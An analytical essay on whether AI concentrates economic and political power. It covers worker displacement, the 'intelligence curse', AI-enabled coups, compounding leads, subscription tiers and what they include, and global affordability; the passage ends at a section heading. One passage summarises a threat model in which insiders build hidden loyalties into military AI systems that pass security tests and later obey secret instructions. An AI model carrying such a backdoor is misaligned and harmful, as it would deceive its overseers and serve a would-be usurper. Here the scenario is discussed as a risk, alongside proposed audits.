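Konwinski's request for public money would worry another group that wants to decentralise AI. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in June 2026 that government control is the most dangerous route to centralised power. He was responding to proposals for the government to own or share in AI companies, which he argues would force officials to decide which companies deserved support and which uses of AI were acceptable. Companies would then put their effort into pleasing politicians, and favoured companies would get protection from new competitors.

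Thierer's best example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines' routes and fares. In the late 1970s President Jimmy Carter asked the economist Alfred Kahn to fix it. Kahn concluded that the airlines had captured the board so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help passengers. Thierer expects worse from AI, because a government with influence over chatbots could also influence what people read. The Trump administration's demand for "ideological neutrality" in the models it buys suggests that a government can try to exert this influence without owning an AI company.

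Clyde Wayne Crews, who wrote the Competitive Enterprise Institute's attack on OpenAI's industrial policy paper, agrees that "the threat is less that private firms will misbehave than that government will". He argues that research subsidies, partnerships and standards boards tend to help a few firms dominate, while small ones struggle with the cost of compliance. The institute's *Misalignment by design* extends the argument to public funding and treats subsidies as a form of regulation, because a "government that finances AI will inevitably seek to shape AI".

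The best objection is that control of AI may become concentrated without government help. The UN panel describes "unprecedented economies of scale" that concentrate control of the most powerful systems among a few. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, Frey (2025) warns that concentration among large technology companies could stifle AI's productive potential just as central government control could. On this view, keeping the state out would leave private power unchecked.

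Thierer and Crews answer that markets have their own checks. Thierer points out that a few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI companies, and argues that communications monopolies survived because governments protected them. He prefers to address the harms that remain with broad taxes and rules that apply to every industry. Crews would rely on contracts, private insurance and customers' freedom to leave.

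The OpenRouter data support part of this answer. When a model loses revenue share, newer models from other companies take about four fifths of the lost share. But models can turn over faster than companies do. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the know-how a developer carries into its next model loses roughly 40 to 50 per cent of its value a year, against 96 per cent for an individual top model, so an established company can keep regaining share with new models. Newcomers also face rising training costs. If these keep growing 3.5-fold a year, a run comparable to one that costs $1 billion today would cost more than $12 billion in two years.

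Thierer and Crews are more convincing when they say that government often makes concentration worse. Louisiana's rebate went to one of the richest companies in the world, and a start-up that rents its compute has little use for a tax break on a $50 billion data centre. Their argument counts against such tax breaks as much as against public ownership.

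## The view that AI concentrates power even when everyone can use it

A start-up can use the same model as Meta, but Meta can afford to run many more copies of it. Some writers therefore expect AI to concentrate power, even though they accept most of what supporters of cheap access say about falling prices and a billion users. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they think that ordinary people have power mainly because others need them, and that a chatbot subscription doesn't change this.

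People who hold this view expect power to concentrate in three ways. Owners of capital would take more of the income that now goes to workers. Rulers and executives would need the cooperation of fewer people. And a company or country with a temporary lead could use its AI to build better AI, until nobody else could catch up.

### Income moves from workers to owners

Rudolf Laine, writing as L Rudolf L, made the argument about income in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024). Labour here means people's mental and physical effort, while capital means productive assets, such as factories, data centres and software, and the money that can buy them. Most employers now need both. Laine expects AI to replace more and more kinds of labour, so employers can buy computing instead of hiring people.

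In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) imagine an AI system that does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the employee costs. If the employee costs $50,000, a company that switches pays $10,000 to the AI's supplier and keeps $40,000. Competition may force the company to pass some of the saving on to customers, but the worker loses an income either way. The worker can still use the same AI for $20 a month, but so can everyone else, so it gives the worker nothing special to sell.

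Companies would probably start by hiring fewer junior staff and only later dismiss people, working upwards through the organisation. Drago and Laine accept that regulation, unions and clients who prefer to deal with a person could slow this.

Money would also buy more than it does now. Rich people and companies often struggle to turn money into results because talented people are rare, hard to recognise and often unwilling to work on somebody else's project. That is why investors pay so much for a stake in a start-up with a few good people. But a company could run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allowed. The boom in small businesses that Altman predicts might then be short. Drago and Laine agree that AI has made it easier to start a company, but think investors may eventually fund hundreds of AI-run start-ups instead of looking for founders.

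Equal access could even help preserve inequality. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to Laine, restates the argument. If AI does all the work, nobody can get ahead by working or founding a business. If everyone also has an equally good AI investment adviser, everyone earns the same return. If one person's $1 million and another's $10,000 both grew tenfold, the first person would still have 100 times as much. Both might live very well, but the poorer one would have no way to catch up.

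This conclusion depends on AI doing nearly all the work. Drago and Laine cite a model by the economists Korinek and Suh in which wages collapse as AI takes over more tasks. In another version of the model, AI quickly takes over many tasks but not the rest, and wages fall sharply before recovering. A fairly small amount of work that only people can do might therefore preserve much of their bargaining power.

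Voters could also redistribute the gains. Drago and Laine doubt that they will. They cite *The Great Leveler*, which found that large reductions in inequality came from total war, revolution, state collapse and plague, and hardly ever from deliberate political choice. This history is discouraging, though most of the people it covers could not vote.

The owners may not stay in charge either. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that people could live off what they own while contributing almost nothing to the economy, but that this probably would not happen by default if AI systems were competing with each other. If that is right, the concentration of wealth among a few people could be a step towards the gradual disempowerment of everyone.

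### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine use "intelligence curse" to mean that once governments and companies get their income from AI, they lose their reason to invest in people. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies.

A government that taxes wages collects more when its citizens earn more. Suppose that educating a child costs $150,000 and adds $250,000 to the tax the child will pay as an adult (the numbers are invented). The government comes out $100,000 ahead, even if it cares nothing for the child. If employers no longer hire people, the government loses the whole $150,000. It may still pay for the school, but only because it wants to or because voters insist.

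Governments in rich countries are still a long way from this point. The US federal government raises most of its revenue from individual income and payroll taxes, which fall mainly on earnings from work. In the average OECD country, taxes on companies supplied only 11.5 per cent of revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether this changes. They think the curse is taking hold when a government's revenue starts to look like that of Norway, which gets about 30 per cent from oil, or Saudi Arabia, which gets about 75 per cent.

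Their own examples suggest that this is a poor test of how a government will treat people. The Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, close to Norway's share from oil. In 2024 an estimated 73.5 per cent of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day, while Norway had an oil fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a closer match. They had similar resource income per person, about $8,000 a year, and in each an autocrat stayed in power for decades. Oman reduced child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths were still 109 per thousand in 2010. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, think the difference depends on what rulers believe they must do to stay in power. Resource money lets rulers neglect people, and they are more likely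 to do so if they think it is safe.

Norway was already a stable democracy with a competent civil service when it found oil. A 2019 study cited by Drago and Laine found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. That finding is encouraging for the United States and Europe, which would also have democratic institutions before the AI money arrived. Drago and Laine reply that AI could be worse than oil, because it keeps improving and could replace the officials and soldiers that even an oil state needs.

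They nevertheless want AI to be widely available. They recommend building AI that makes its users' work more valuable instead of replacing it, and strengthening democratic institutions before people lose their economic bargaining power. On this view, a cheap model's effect on its users' jobs matters more than how many people can afford it.

### Fewer people needed to hold power

Rulers today depend on supporters who may refuse an order. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) warn that an army and police force of obedient drones and robots would end this dependence.

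Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways a small group, or even one person, might use highly capable AI to take over a state. A head of government or a general could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone at an AI developer could build secret loyalties into military systems, which would pass their security tests and later obey hidden instructions. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use its skill at hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design to gain power until they could seize the rest. They think this could happen in an established democracy.

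Cheap public access does little about either kind of loyalty. If an army's machines obey one person, giving citizens chatbots hardly helps. Access helps much more when the danger is a monopoly on the best AI, because journalists, courts and rival politicians can then use comparable systems to detect and resist a plot. Restricted releases therefore have a political drawback, even when the developer has a good safety reason, as Anthropic had with Claude Mythos, because they give approved users abilities that nobody else has. But a public release could give the same abilities to criminals, so sharing a model with several independent institutions may be better than either extreme.

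Davidson and colleagues want developers to share advanced systems with more than one body, set rules against using AI to seize power, and have the systems checked for hidden loyalties. They say governments should limit what officials may use AI for, supervise developers more closely and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. These measures work only if no single person can waive them, including a president who might order a supplier to remove a restriction.

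Software could also make a coup harder. Drago and Laine point out that although an automated army needs fewer people to go along with an order, programmers can write limits on its use into code, whereas human armies rely partly on custom. A drone programmed not to operate inside the country without a court's approval might be more dependable than a frightened conscript. Drago and Laine are unsure whether coups will become easier overall, which seems right because the answer depends on who can change the code.

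So far there are only modest signs that officials and executives need fewer people. The US Department of Transportation planned to write rules faster with fewer lawyers, but it kept over 50,000 employees. AI developers still depend on their staff, many of whom publicly called for a slower pace in July 2026. If AI did most of the research, executives would have less reason to listen to them.

### A temporary lead becomes permanent

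Rivals have usually caught up with whoever led in AI, but MacAskill and Moorhouse explain why this might stop. They estimate that human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 per cent a year. In 2025 the amount of work AI systems could do was growing about 25-fold a year, because each year developers needed about a tenth as much computing for a given ability and had about 2.5 times as much for running models.

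This makes little difference while AI's share of research is tiny. But suppose AI and human researchers each contribute one unit of work. A year later, on these trends, people contribute about 1.04 units and AI contributes 25, so the total has grown 13-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse think growth on this scale could compress a century of technological progress into a decade.

Progress would be faster still if AI systems found better methods for training and running AI, and the improved systems then found more. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a software feedback loop. Feedback loops can fizzle out. Photocopiers presumably helped engineers design better photocopiers, but too little for the effect to last. For AI progress to keep accelerating without more chips, each doubling of research effort has to make the software at least twice as good. Estimates from several areas of software suggest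 that it generally does, and MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even.

Acceleration matters for power because it turns a fixed delay into a widening relative gap. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with two economies on the same path, one of them always one period behind. With ordinary exponential growth, the follower's size at time *t* is e^*t* and the leader's is e^(*t*+1), so the leader is always about 2.7 times as large. If growth speeds up, with sizes of e^(*t*²) and e^((*t*+1)²), the ratio becomes e^(2*t*+1). The leader is then about 2.7 times as large at the start, 20 times after one period and 150 times after two, even though the follower has made no mistakes and is also growing extremely fast.

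This weakens the argument based on falling prices. The cheap AI available to the public mostly has last year's capabilities. Being a year behind is a fairly small disadvantage if AI improves at a steady pace, but if progress accelerates, the disadvantage grows every year, even though the cheap models keep getting better.

A leader could also turn a short lead into lasting assets. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention buying up scarce minerals and sites for power plants, filing very broad patents and influencing regulation before others see what is at stake. Because new power plants in the United States wait so long for a grid connection, a company there that already has electricity has a head start that rivals can't easily overcome with better software.

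After that, AI could help keep a regime in place. Human supporters die or change their minds, but a government could save a copy of a loyal AI system and keep replacing its AI officials with fresh copies. Better surveillance would help it find dissidents, although MacAskill and Moorhouse note that surveillance could also expose people plotting a coup.

The formula assumes that the follower's delay stays the same, but in practice rivals can shorten it by copying methods, hiring staff and buying chips. The OpenRouter data show no lasting lead among models on sale, but they cannot show how far ahead a developer is with the models it keeps for its own research, which matter most for a feedback loop. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter take the loop seriously enough to want a way of slowing it, but their concern doesn't establish how fast it is or whether one company will move far ahead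 of the others.

MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to act before any such lead appears. They would spread data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keep the most advanced AI available to many parties. They largely agree with supporters of wide access, but want that access to include the best models and the hardware needed to run them.

### What AI experts expect

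Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI. The study used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

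Power centralisation came fourth in expected severity, averaging 3.47 out of 5, but the three risks above it (dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks) each averaged only 3.49. Experts gave power centralisation an 18 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual, and 11 per cent if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5 per cent included it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent.

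The panel also agreed that AI users were extremely vulnerable to this risk, so they evidently don't think that using AI protects people from those who control it. One panellist called centralisation stubborn because "the same entities developing AI are often best positioned to capture its benefits".

The 18 per cent covers more than the chance of a dictatorship. Saeri and colleagues defined this risk to include an unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as concentrated power, and a harm could count as catastrophic if it caused more than $100 billion in financial losses. An event much less dramatic than a coup could cause losses that large. Authoritarian lock-in also counted, so an expert could have had either kind of outcome in mind.

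The estimate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 12 to 25 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Power centralisation was also among the risks on which the experts disagreed more. The study is good evidence that many specialists consider the danger serious, but it doesn't show which of the three mechanisms they found convincing.

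### AI's leaders and earlier tycoons

If AI is already concentrating power, its leaders should rival the great industrialists. The Economist's *Could AI’s leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* tested this in 2026. It examined 11 waves of technology in America over 150 years, from railways to the internet, and chose the five people who did most to control and spread each one. It then compared them with Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

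The ranking combined personal wealth, a subjective score for control over the business, and the revenue, employment and market value of each person's companies at their peak. The Economist adjusted the figures for the size of the economy or population at the time, and called the result a best estimate because many of the older records are poor.

Henry Ford came first. In 1925 his family owned all of his company, which employed about 0.15 per cent of Americans. Musk came eighth and Zuckerberg eleventh, mainly because of cars, rockets and social media. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, whose power comes more directly from AI, were all in the bottom half. Their organisations have few workers, and none of the three has anything like Ford's control. OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in 2023, Amodei owns only a small stake in Anthropic, and Hassabis reports to someone else.

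This is a partial test of the first mechanism, the movement of income to owners. If AI had already made its leaders exceptionally rich by historical standards, their wealth and their companies' value would have placed them higher in the ranking. But capital can gain without any one person becoming as rich as Rockefeller, because the profits may go to millions of shareholders or to suppliers such as Nvidia, whose chief executive was not among the five. Fortunes can also change quickly. In July 2026 Fortune (2026) described Musk as close to a trillionaire after SpaceX sold shares to the public. A trillion dollars is about 3 per cent of American GDP, twice Rockefeller's share at his peak, though Musk's wealth comes from much more than AI.

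The ranking cannot test whether executives need fewer people, because it counts a large workforce as a sign of power. An executive who replaced half the staff with AI would fall in the ranking, but might have more freedom to ignore those who remained. Ford's workers increased his influence over American life, but he depended on them to build his cars.

It also cannot show whether a lead in AI will last. The Economist itself says that the AI leaders may be many years from their peak. It also observes that governments eventually restrained many earlier tycoons, most famously in 1911, when the Supreme Court ordered Standard Oil to be split into 34 companies. Rockefeller had founded the company 41 years earlier. If AI progress accelerates as MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, governments may have to act much faster than that.

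## What a cheap subscription gives its user

For about $20 a month, OpenAI's customers can use its best public model, while Anthropic's get only weaker models unless they pay extra. Paying customers also face limits on how much they can use. Andreessen's remark that half a billion people have "the world's best AI on their phone" therefore overstates what even many paying customers have, and most users pay nothing.

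### What each plan includes

OpenAI's current models come in three main sizes. Luna is small and cheap, Sol is for everyday work and Astra is the most capable. ChatGPT has a chat window (Chat), an agent for longer jobs (Work) and a programming tool (Codex). Anthropic's best public model is Claude Fable 5.2.

The terms below come mainly from the developers' help pages, including OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*. Google's prices date from May 2026, when it reorganised its plans, according to The Decoder's *Google overhauls its AI subscriptions at I/O 2026 with three tiers* (2026).

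| Plan and monthly price | Best model included | Usage limit | Beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Free | GPT-6 Luna in Chat | Lowest | Wait or upgrade |
| OpenAI Plus, $20 | GPT-6.2 Astra in Work and Codex, GPT-6.2 Sol in Chat | One allowance for all three, except quick "Instant" chat | Wait, upgrade or buy credits |
| OpenAI Pro, $100 or $200 | Astra in Chat as well | Larger allowance | Wait, upgrade or buy credits |
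| OpenAI Pro, $500 | The same, with a faster version of Astra | Largest allowance | Wait or buy credits |
| Anthropic Free | No Fable model | Lowest | Wait or upgrade |
| Anthropic Pro, $20 | Weaker Claude models | Weekly limit, which does not cover Fable | Pay by use, as for all use of Fable |
| Anthropic Max, $100 or $200 | Fable 5.2 | Up to half the weekly limit can go on Fable | Pay by use or switch to a weaker model |
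| Google Free | A basic Gemini model | Lowest | Wait or upgrade |
| Google AI Pro, $19.99 | Gemini's Pro model | Four times the free limit | Credits, in its coding tool |
| Google AI Ultra, $99.99 or $200 | Pro models and the Deep Think reasoning mode | Up to 20 times a lower plan's limit | Credits, in its coding tool |

OpenAI's Go, a cheaper paid plan, has the same chat model as the free plan, and Google's AI Plus doubles the free limits for $7.99. Anthropic's Ultra plan has the same terms for Fable as Max. Since launching version 5.2, Anthropic has also offered some subscribers extra Fable use for a limited time.

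How far an allowance goes depends mostly on the model. Before OpenAI merged its allowances in December, it estimated that a Plus subscriber could send 5 to 45 messages to GPT-6 Astra in five hours, or 350 to 3,000 to GPT-6 Luna, according to its *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex*. Someone with demanding tasks might therefore average one Astra message an hour, and a weekly limit could stop them sooner.

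Even a plan's usage limit can be hard to establish. Thurrott's *Google I/O* puts the limit on Google's $100 plan at five times that of AI Plus, while Android Central's *Google’s new $100 AI plan* (2026) puts it at five times that of AI Pro. AI Pro allows twice as much use as AI Plus, so the second limit is twice the first.

More expensive plans can also bring earlier access. Google promises Ultra subscribers new models first and gives their requests priority in its coding tool. OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, to its Pro and top business customers on 29 September. Subscribers on its $20 plan got them on 2 December, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Nine weeks is a short delay, but it would matter more if AI progress sped up as MacAskill and Moorhouse describe.

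### Claude Mythos and the public release of Fable

For about two months in 2026, no subscription at any price included Anthropic's best model. In April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only through Project Glasswing, a programme for companies and security professionals who would use it to find and fix software flaws.

Anthropic's reason was security. It said AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. If Anthropic had sold the model to everyone at once, attackers could have used it to look for the same flaws before anyone had fixed them.

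Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* supports giving defenders a head start but points out that Anthropic also had commercial reasons to restrict the release. It was already short of compute for its customers, and giving subscribers access would have made the shortage worse because they do not pay for each use. The restriction also made it harder for competitors to copy the model by distillation (training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers). Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

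These motives are compatible, and Anthropic's later conduct fits both. It kept restrictions on cybersecurity after releasing a similar model to the public, which suggests the danger was not just a pretext. It also soon rationed that model because of demand.

The restriction still disadvantaged everyone outside the programme. A small software company could not use Mythos to check its own code, so it had to hope that somebody with access would find and report the flaws. The public also had to trust Anthropic's account of what the model could do and its choice of who should have it. Giving defenders a head start is a good reason to accept these drawbacks for a few months, but a much weaker reason to make the restriction permanent.

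On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model open to the public, and gave the more permissive Mythos 5 to already vetted partners. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports that Fable blocks answers in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and that Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers most of those requests instead. Anthropic said that at least 95 per cent of sessions ran entirely on Fable, but conceded that its filters might block some harmless requests.

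Before the release, only approved users had access to this class of model. Afterwards, their advantage over everyone else was limited to a few subjects. Someone who wants to analyse a contract or write a program now has nearly the same thing as full access. An independent security researcher gained much less, because the filters apply to the work that made Mythos valuable.

### How Fable 5 left the $20 plan

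After the public release, it was still unclear who would be able to afford the model. At first, Anthropic let subscribers, including those on the $20 Pro plan, spend up to half their weekly limit on Fable 5 at no extra cost. But it planned to end this and charge everyone by use because it was worried about compute. *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) reports that subscribers knew the offer was temporary and that some were losing sleep trying to make the most of it.

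In July Anthropic partly changed its mind. From 20 July, the $100 and $200 Max plans would keep Fable 5, still for up to half the weekly limit. Pro subscribers would get a one-time $100 credit and then pay by use. Anthropic also ended a period of bonus usage that day, which cut the regular limits by a third, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*. A Max subscriber who could previously use 75 of 150 weekly units on Fable could now use 50 of 100.

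Willison and The Decoder attribute the reversal to competition, especially from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which The Decoder says performs similarly at a third of the cost. Willison asks why anyone would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without the company's best model. This supports the argument that competition protects customers, though it protected those paying $100 much better than those paying $20. Anthropic has applied the same terms to Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the change was more than a brief response to a shortage.

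### How OpenAI rationed Astra

OpenAI treated its $20 subscribers better. It launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and a day later Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, said the rollout had reached the Plus plan. But many subscribers could not find the model because Plus included it only in Work and Codex, according to Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex*. Using it in the ordinary chat window required a Pro plan, which allowed 50 messages a week for $100 or 200 messages a week for $200.

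Sam Altman called the rollout "messy", and OpenAI gave paying users an extra reset of their usage limit for each day they had to wait. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own safety framework, and a spokesperson said such a large model needed a lot of compute. As with Mythos, the safety concern and the shortage of chips both favoured restricting access, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much each mattered.

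The terms for GPT-6.2 Astra are similar. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Plus subscribers could use it in Work and Codex from its launch on 17 November, the same day as customers on more expensive plans. In the chat window, they have had the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol since 23 November, according to *OpenAI Admits GPT-6.2 Billing Error* (Faisal, 2026). A $20 subscriber therefore got OpenAI's newest and best public model immediately, and the main restriction was on how much they could use it.

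That restriction soon tightened. In late November Sottiaux announced that OpenAI had been undercounting use of both new models. Subscribers would now reach their limits 40 per cent faster on Astra and 25 per cent faster on Sol, though every paid account got one reset as compensation. If this means that each Astra job now counts for 1.4 times as much, an allowance that used to cover 14 jobs now covers 10.

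In December OpenAI also combined the allowances for Chat, Work and Codex, so heavy use of one can now leave a subscriber with less of the others. OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits* says the company expected that most users would not have to wait for a reset more often than before. But Keverenge's (2026) *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* notes that a week before the change, OpenAI had not disclosed the size of the combined allowance. One Plus subscriber then reported using a quarter of a five-hour allowance in seven minutes, according to TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’*. A few such complaints show that a subscriber can have trouble predicting what $20 will buy next month, but not how the change affected the typical user, who may only ask short questions.

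### One job or 50,000

Developer prices give a clearer idea of what money buys because they are per token. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, and GPT-6 Astra costs the same, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. At those prices, a job that involves reading 1,000,000 tokens, several long books' worth, and writing 200,000 costs $20, half for reading and half for writing. Anthropic's $100 credit for Pro subscribers would have covered five such jobs, while a company with $1 million can pay for 50,000.

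A monthly subscription may buy more use than $20 does at these prices, since the developer sets the allowance and many subscribers use little of it, but it will not buy 50,000 times as much. Falling prices do not close the gap either. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices of $8 and $40, the same job costs $16, so $20 buys 1.25 jobs and the company's $1 million buys 62,500, which is still 50,000 times as many.

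Extra runs are most valuable on tasks where success is rare but easy to recognise. If each attempt to find a flaw in a program has one chance in 10,000 of working, a person with a single run will almost certainly fail. With 50,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is above 99 per cent. The company can test each supposed flaw automatically and ignore the failures. Extra runs help in the same way when searching for a mathematical proof that software can check, or for a faster version of a program.

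Extra runs also help when there are many separate tasks. A company could review 50,000 contracts, or write a different message to each of 50,000 voters. A company trying to stop a new regulation could search every earlier rule and court decision for grounds to challenge it, while a resident with one run would have to choose where to look.

For many everyday purposes, though, the second run adds little. If a model explains a medical bill correctly 95 times out of 100, one run is usually enough, and a millionaire with the same bill will get an explanation that is hardly any better.

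Running a model again may not help when nobody can tell which answer is right. A user can ask it a yes-or-no question many times and take the majority answer. If the model's errors are independent, the majority of 50,000 answers will almost certainly be right when the model is right 60 per cent of the time, and almost certainly wrong when it is right only 40 per cent of the time. In practice, copies of the same model often make the same mistakes, so even when the model is usually right, taking the majority helps less than this calculation suggests.

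A large budget can also run into limits outside the computer. The 50,000 jobs would produce 10 billion tokens of text, far more than the staff of most companies could read. Running more jobs will not make a laboratory experiment finish or a power plant connect to the grid any sooner.

A larger AI budget helps with some of a person's tasks more than others. A tenant with a $20 plan may get about as good an explanation of a lease as someone with a much larger budget. But if the tenant and a rich landlord go to court, the landlord can use AI to search far more cases and test far more arguments.

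### What the price means in poorer countries

Twenty dollars a month is cheap only by the standards of rich countries. AI Governance for All's *Artificial Intelligence for the few* applies a United Nations target for broadband, which counts a service as affordable if it costs no more than 2 per cent of national income per person. A $20 plan costs $240 a year, so it meets the target in countries where income per person is at least $12,000. A $200 plan would require $120,000, and the essay found no country where it met the target.

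The essay's conclusion that only a handful of wealthy countries can afford the $20 plan seems too pessimistic, because dozens of countries meet the World Bank's threshold for a high-income country, which is above $12,000. But the $12,000 test does exclude India and most of Africa. In Uganda, Tanzania, Pakistan and Haiti, a year of the $200 plan costs more than the average person's annual income, so even the $20 plan would take more than a tenth of it.

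By the same standard, the essay finds that only the top fifth of earners in the United States can afford the $200 plan and that the poorest tenth can afford neither plan. The standard is strict, since many people spend more than 2 per cent of their income on something they find useful. It also ignores free plans and local prices. OpenAI launched Go in India in August 2025 at 399 rupees a month, or about $4.60, which is roughly 2 per cent of average income there. But Go does not include the best models, so people in poorer countries have so far mostly been offered a cheaper, more limited product rather than a discount on the same one.

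Some companies have gone further and given plans away. In India, OpenAI offered a free year of Go to anyone who signed up from 4 November 2025. Google and the telephone company Reliance Jio offered eligible customers 18 months of Google AI Pro. Airtel, Jio's rival, had already offered its roughly 360 million customers a free year of the paid plan from Perplexity, an AI search company. In Estonia, the government's AI Leap programme started in 2025 with about 20,000 secondary-school students and OpenAI as a partner.

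These offers reach far more people than a $20 price would, and Jio's included a plan that Americans pay for. But the Indian offers are promotions to win customers in a huge market, and the companies can charge those customers or move them to a weaker model when the free period ends. A government that negotiates for a whole school system has more bargaining power than a single subscriber, because it can ask for fixed terms and take thousands of users elsewhere if the company refuses.

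What a paying customer gets can also depend on location. When OpenAI launched its dots, it said they were not available to Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, although those subscribers could easily afford the service.

### Who gains from access

People with the same access to AI get different results from it. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer gave them, at different times, an AI assistant that suggested replies during conversations with customers. Agents with access resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. The less experienced and less skilled agents improved by about 30 per cent, while the best became only slightly faster and their work got slightly worse. Weaker agents seem to have picked up the habits of good ones through the assistant, so the gap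 between them narrowed in this job.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite in an experiment in Kenya, which randomly gave some of 640 small-business owners an AI adviser over WhatsApp. On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing well beforehand did about 15 per cent better with it, and those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8 per cent worse. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they chose to follow and how they carried it out.

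The contrast may arise because support agents deal with many similar problems, and the assistant had learned from people who solved them well. A shopkeeper given five plausible suggestions has to know which one suits the shop, and an owner already struggling may be worse at judging that. If this explanation is right, cheap AI will do most to equalise results in routine work and least in running a business, where Altman expects a boom.

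Both studies used models much weaker than today's, and a better model might give struggling owners fewer bad ideas to choose from. They also compared people with AI to people without it. Neither tested what happens when everybody has some AI and a few people can afford 50,000 times as much, which is closer to what critics of concentration worry about.

### What a subscriber cannot do

A subscriber can choose among the models in a plan, set how long a model should think, and cancel, but cannot inspect the model. In April 2026, Stratechery reported, users complained that Anthropic had made Claude worse over the previous month or so. They could compare new answers with old ones, but they could not look inside the system to find out whether anything had changed.

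Subscribers cannot change the model either. If Fable's filters wrongly flag a biology student's question as dangerous, the student can rephrase it or accept an answer from the weaker model, but cannot adjust the filter. Subscribers also lose access to a model when the developer withdraws it, whereas someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep it. OpenAI does not sell its Pro plans by the year, so customers cannot fix the price for longer than a month.

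Subscribers have little chance of a successful appeal. OpenAI says its support staff will not investigate why someone on a personal plan reached a Work or Codex limit sooner than expected, and a job can use up the allowance even if the model fails to finish it. Staff cannot reset a limit, but OpenAI says they can look into usage it has counted wrongly and review an account it has restricted by mistake. Those procedures deal with errors in applying the rules, so a subscriber who thinks the rules themselves are unfair, or who wants a withdrawn model back, can only complain or leave.

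Complaining or leaving sometimes works when enough subscribers do it or might do it. In September 2026 OpenAI told some of its $200 subscribers that it would reduce their allowance. A month later it cancelled the reduction and doubled the allowance of those who already had the lower one. The price stayed the same. Subscribers ended up with a better deal, but OpenAI made both decisions and could change the allowance again.

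Losing access can also leave people worse off than if they had never had it. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave some of nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students a chatbot based on GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students who never had one, but 17 per cent worse on an exam taken without it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Users who want to be able to leave a provider therefore have a reason to keep practising the skills it replaces.

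## How concentrated the AI supply chain is and how far policy can change it

ChatGPT and Claude compete for subscribers, but both depend on chips that TSMC packages and on circuits that only ASML's machines can print. Akimitsu measured concentration across the AI supply chain on one scale and found that models, which get most of regulators' attention, are the least concentrated layer. Concentration rises steeply towards chips and minerals, where competition authorities have little reach.

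### Measuring each layer

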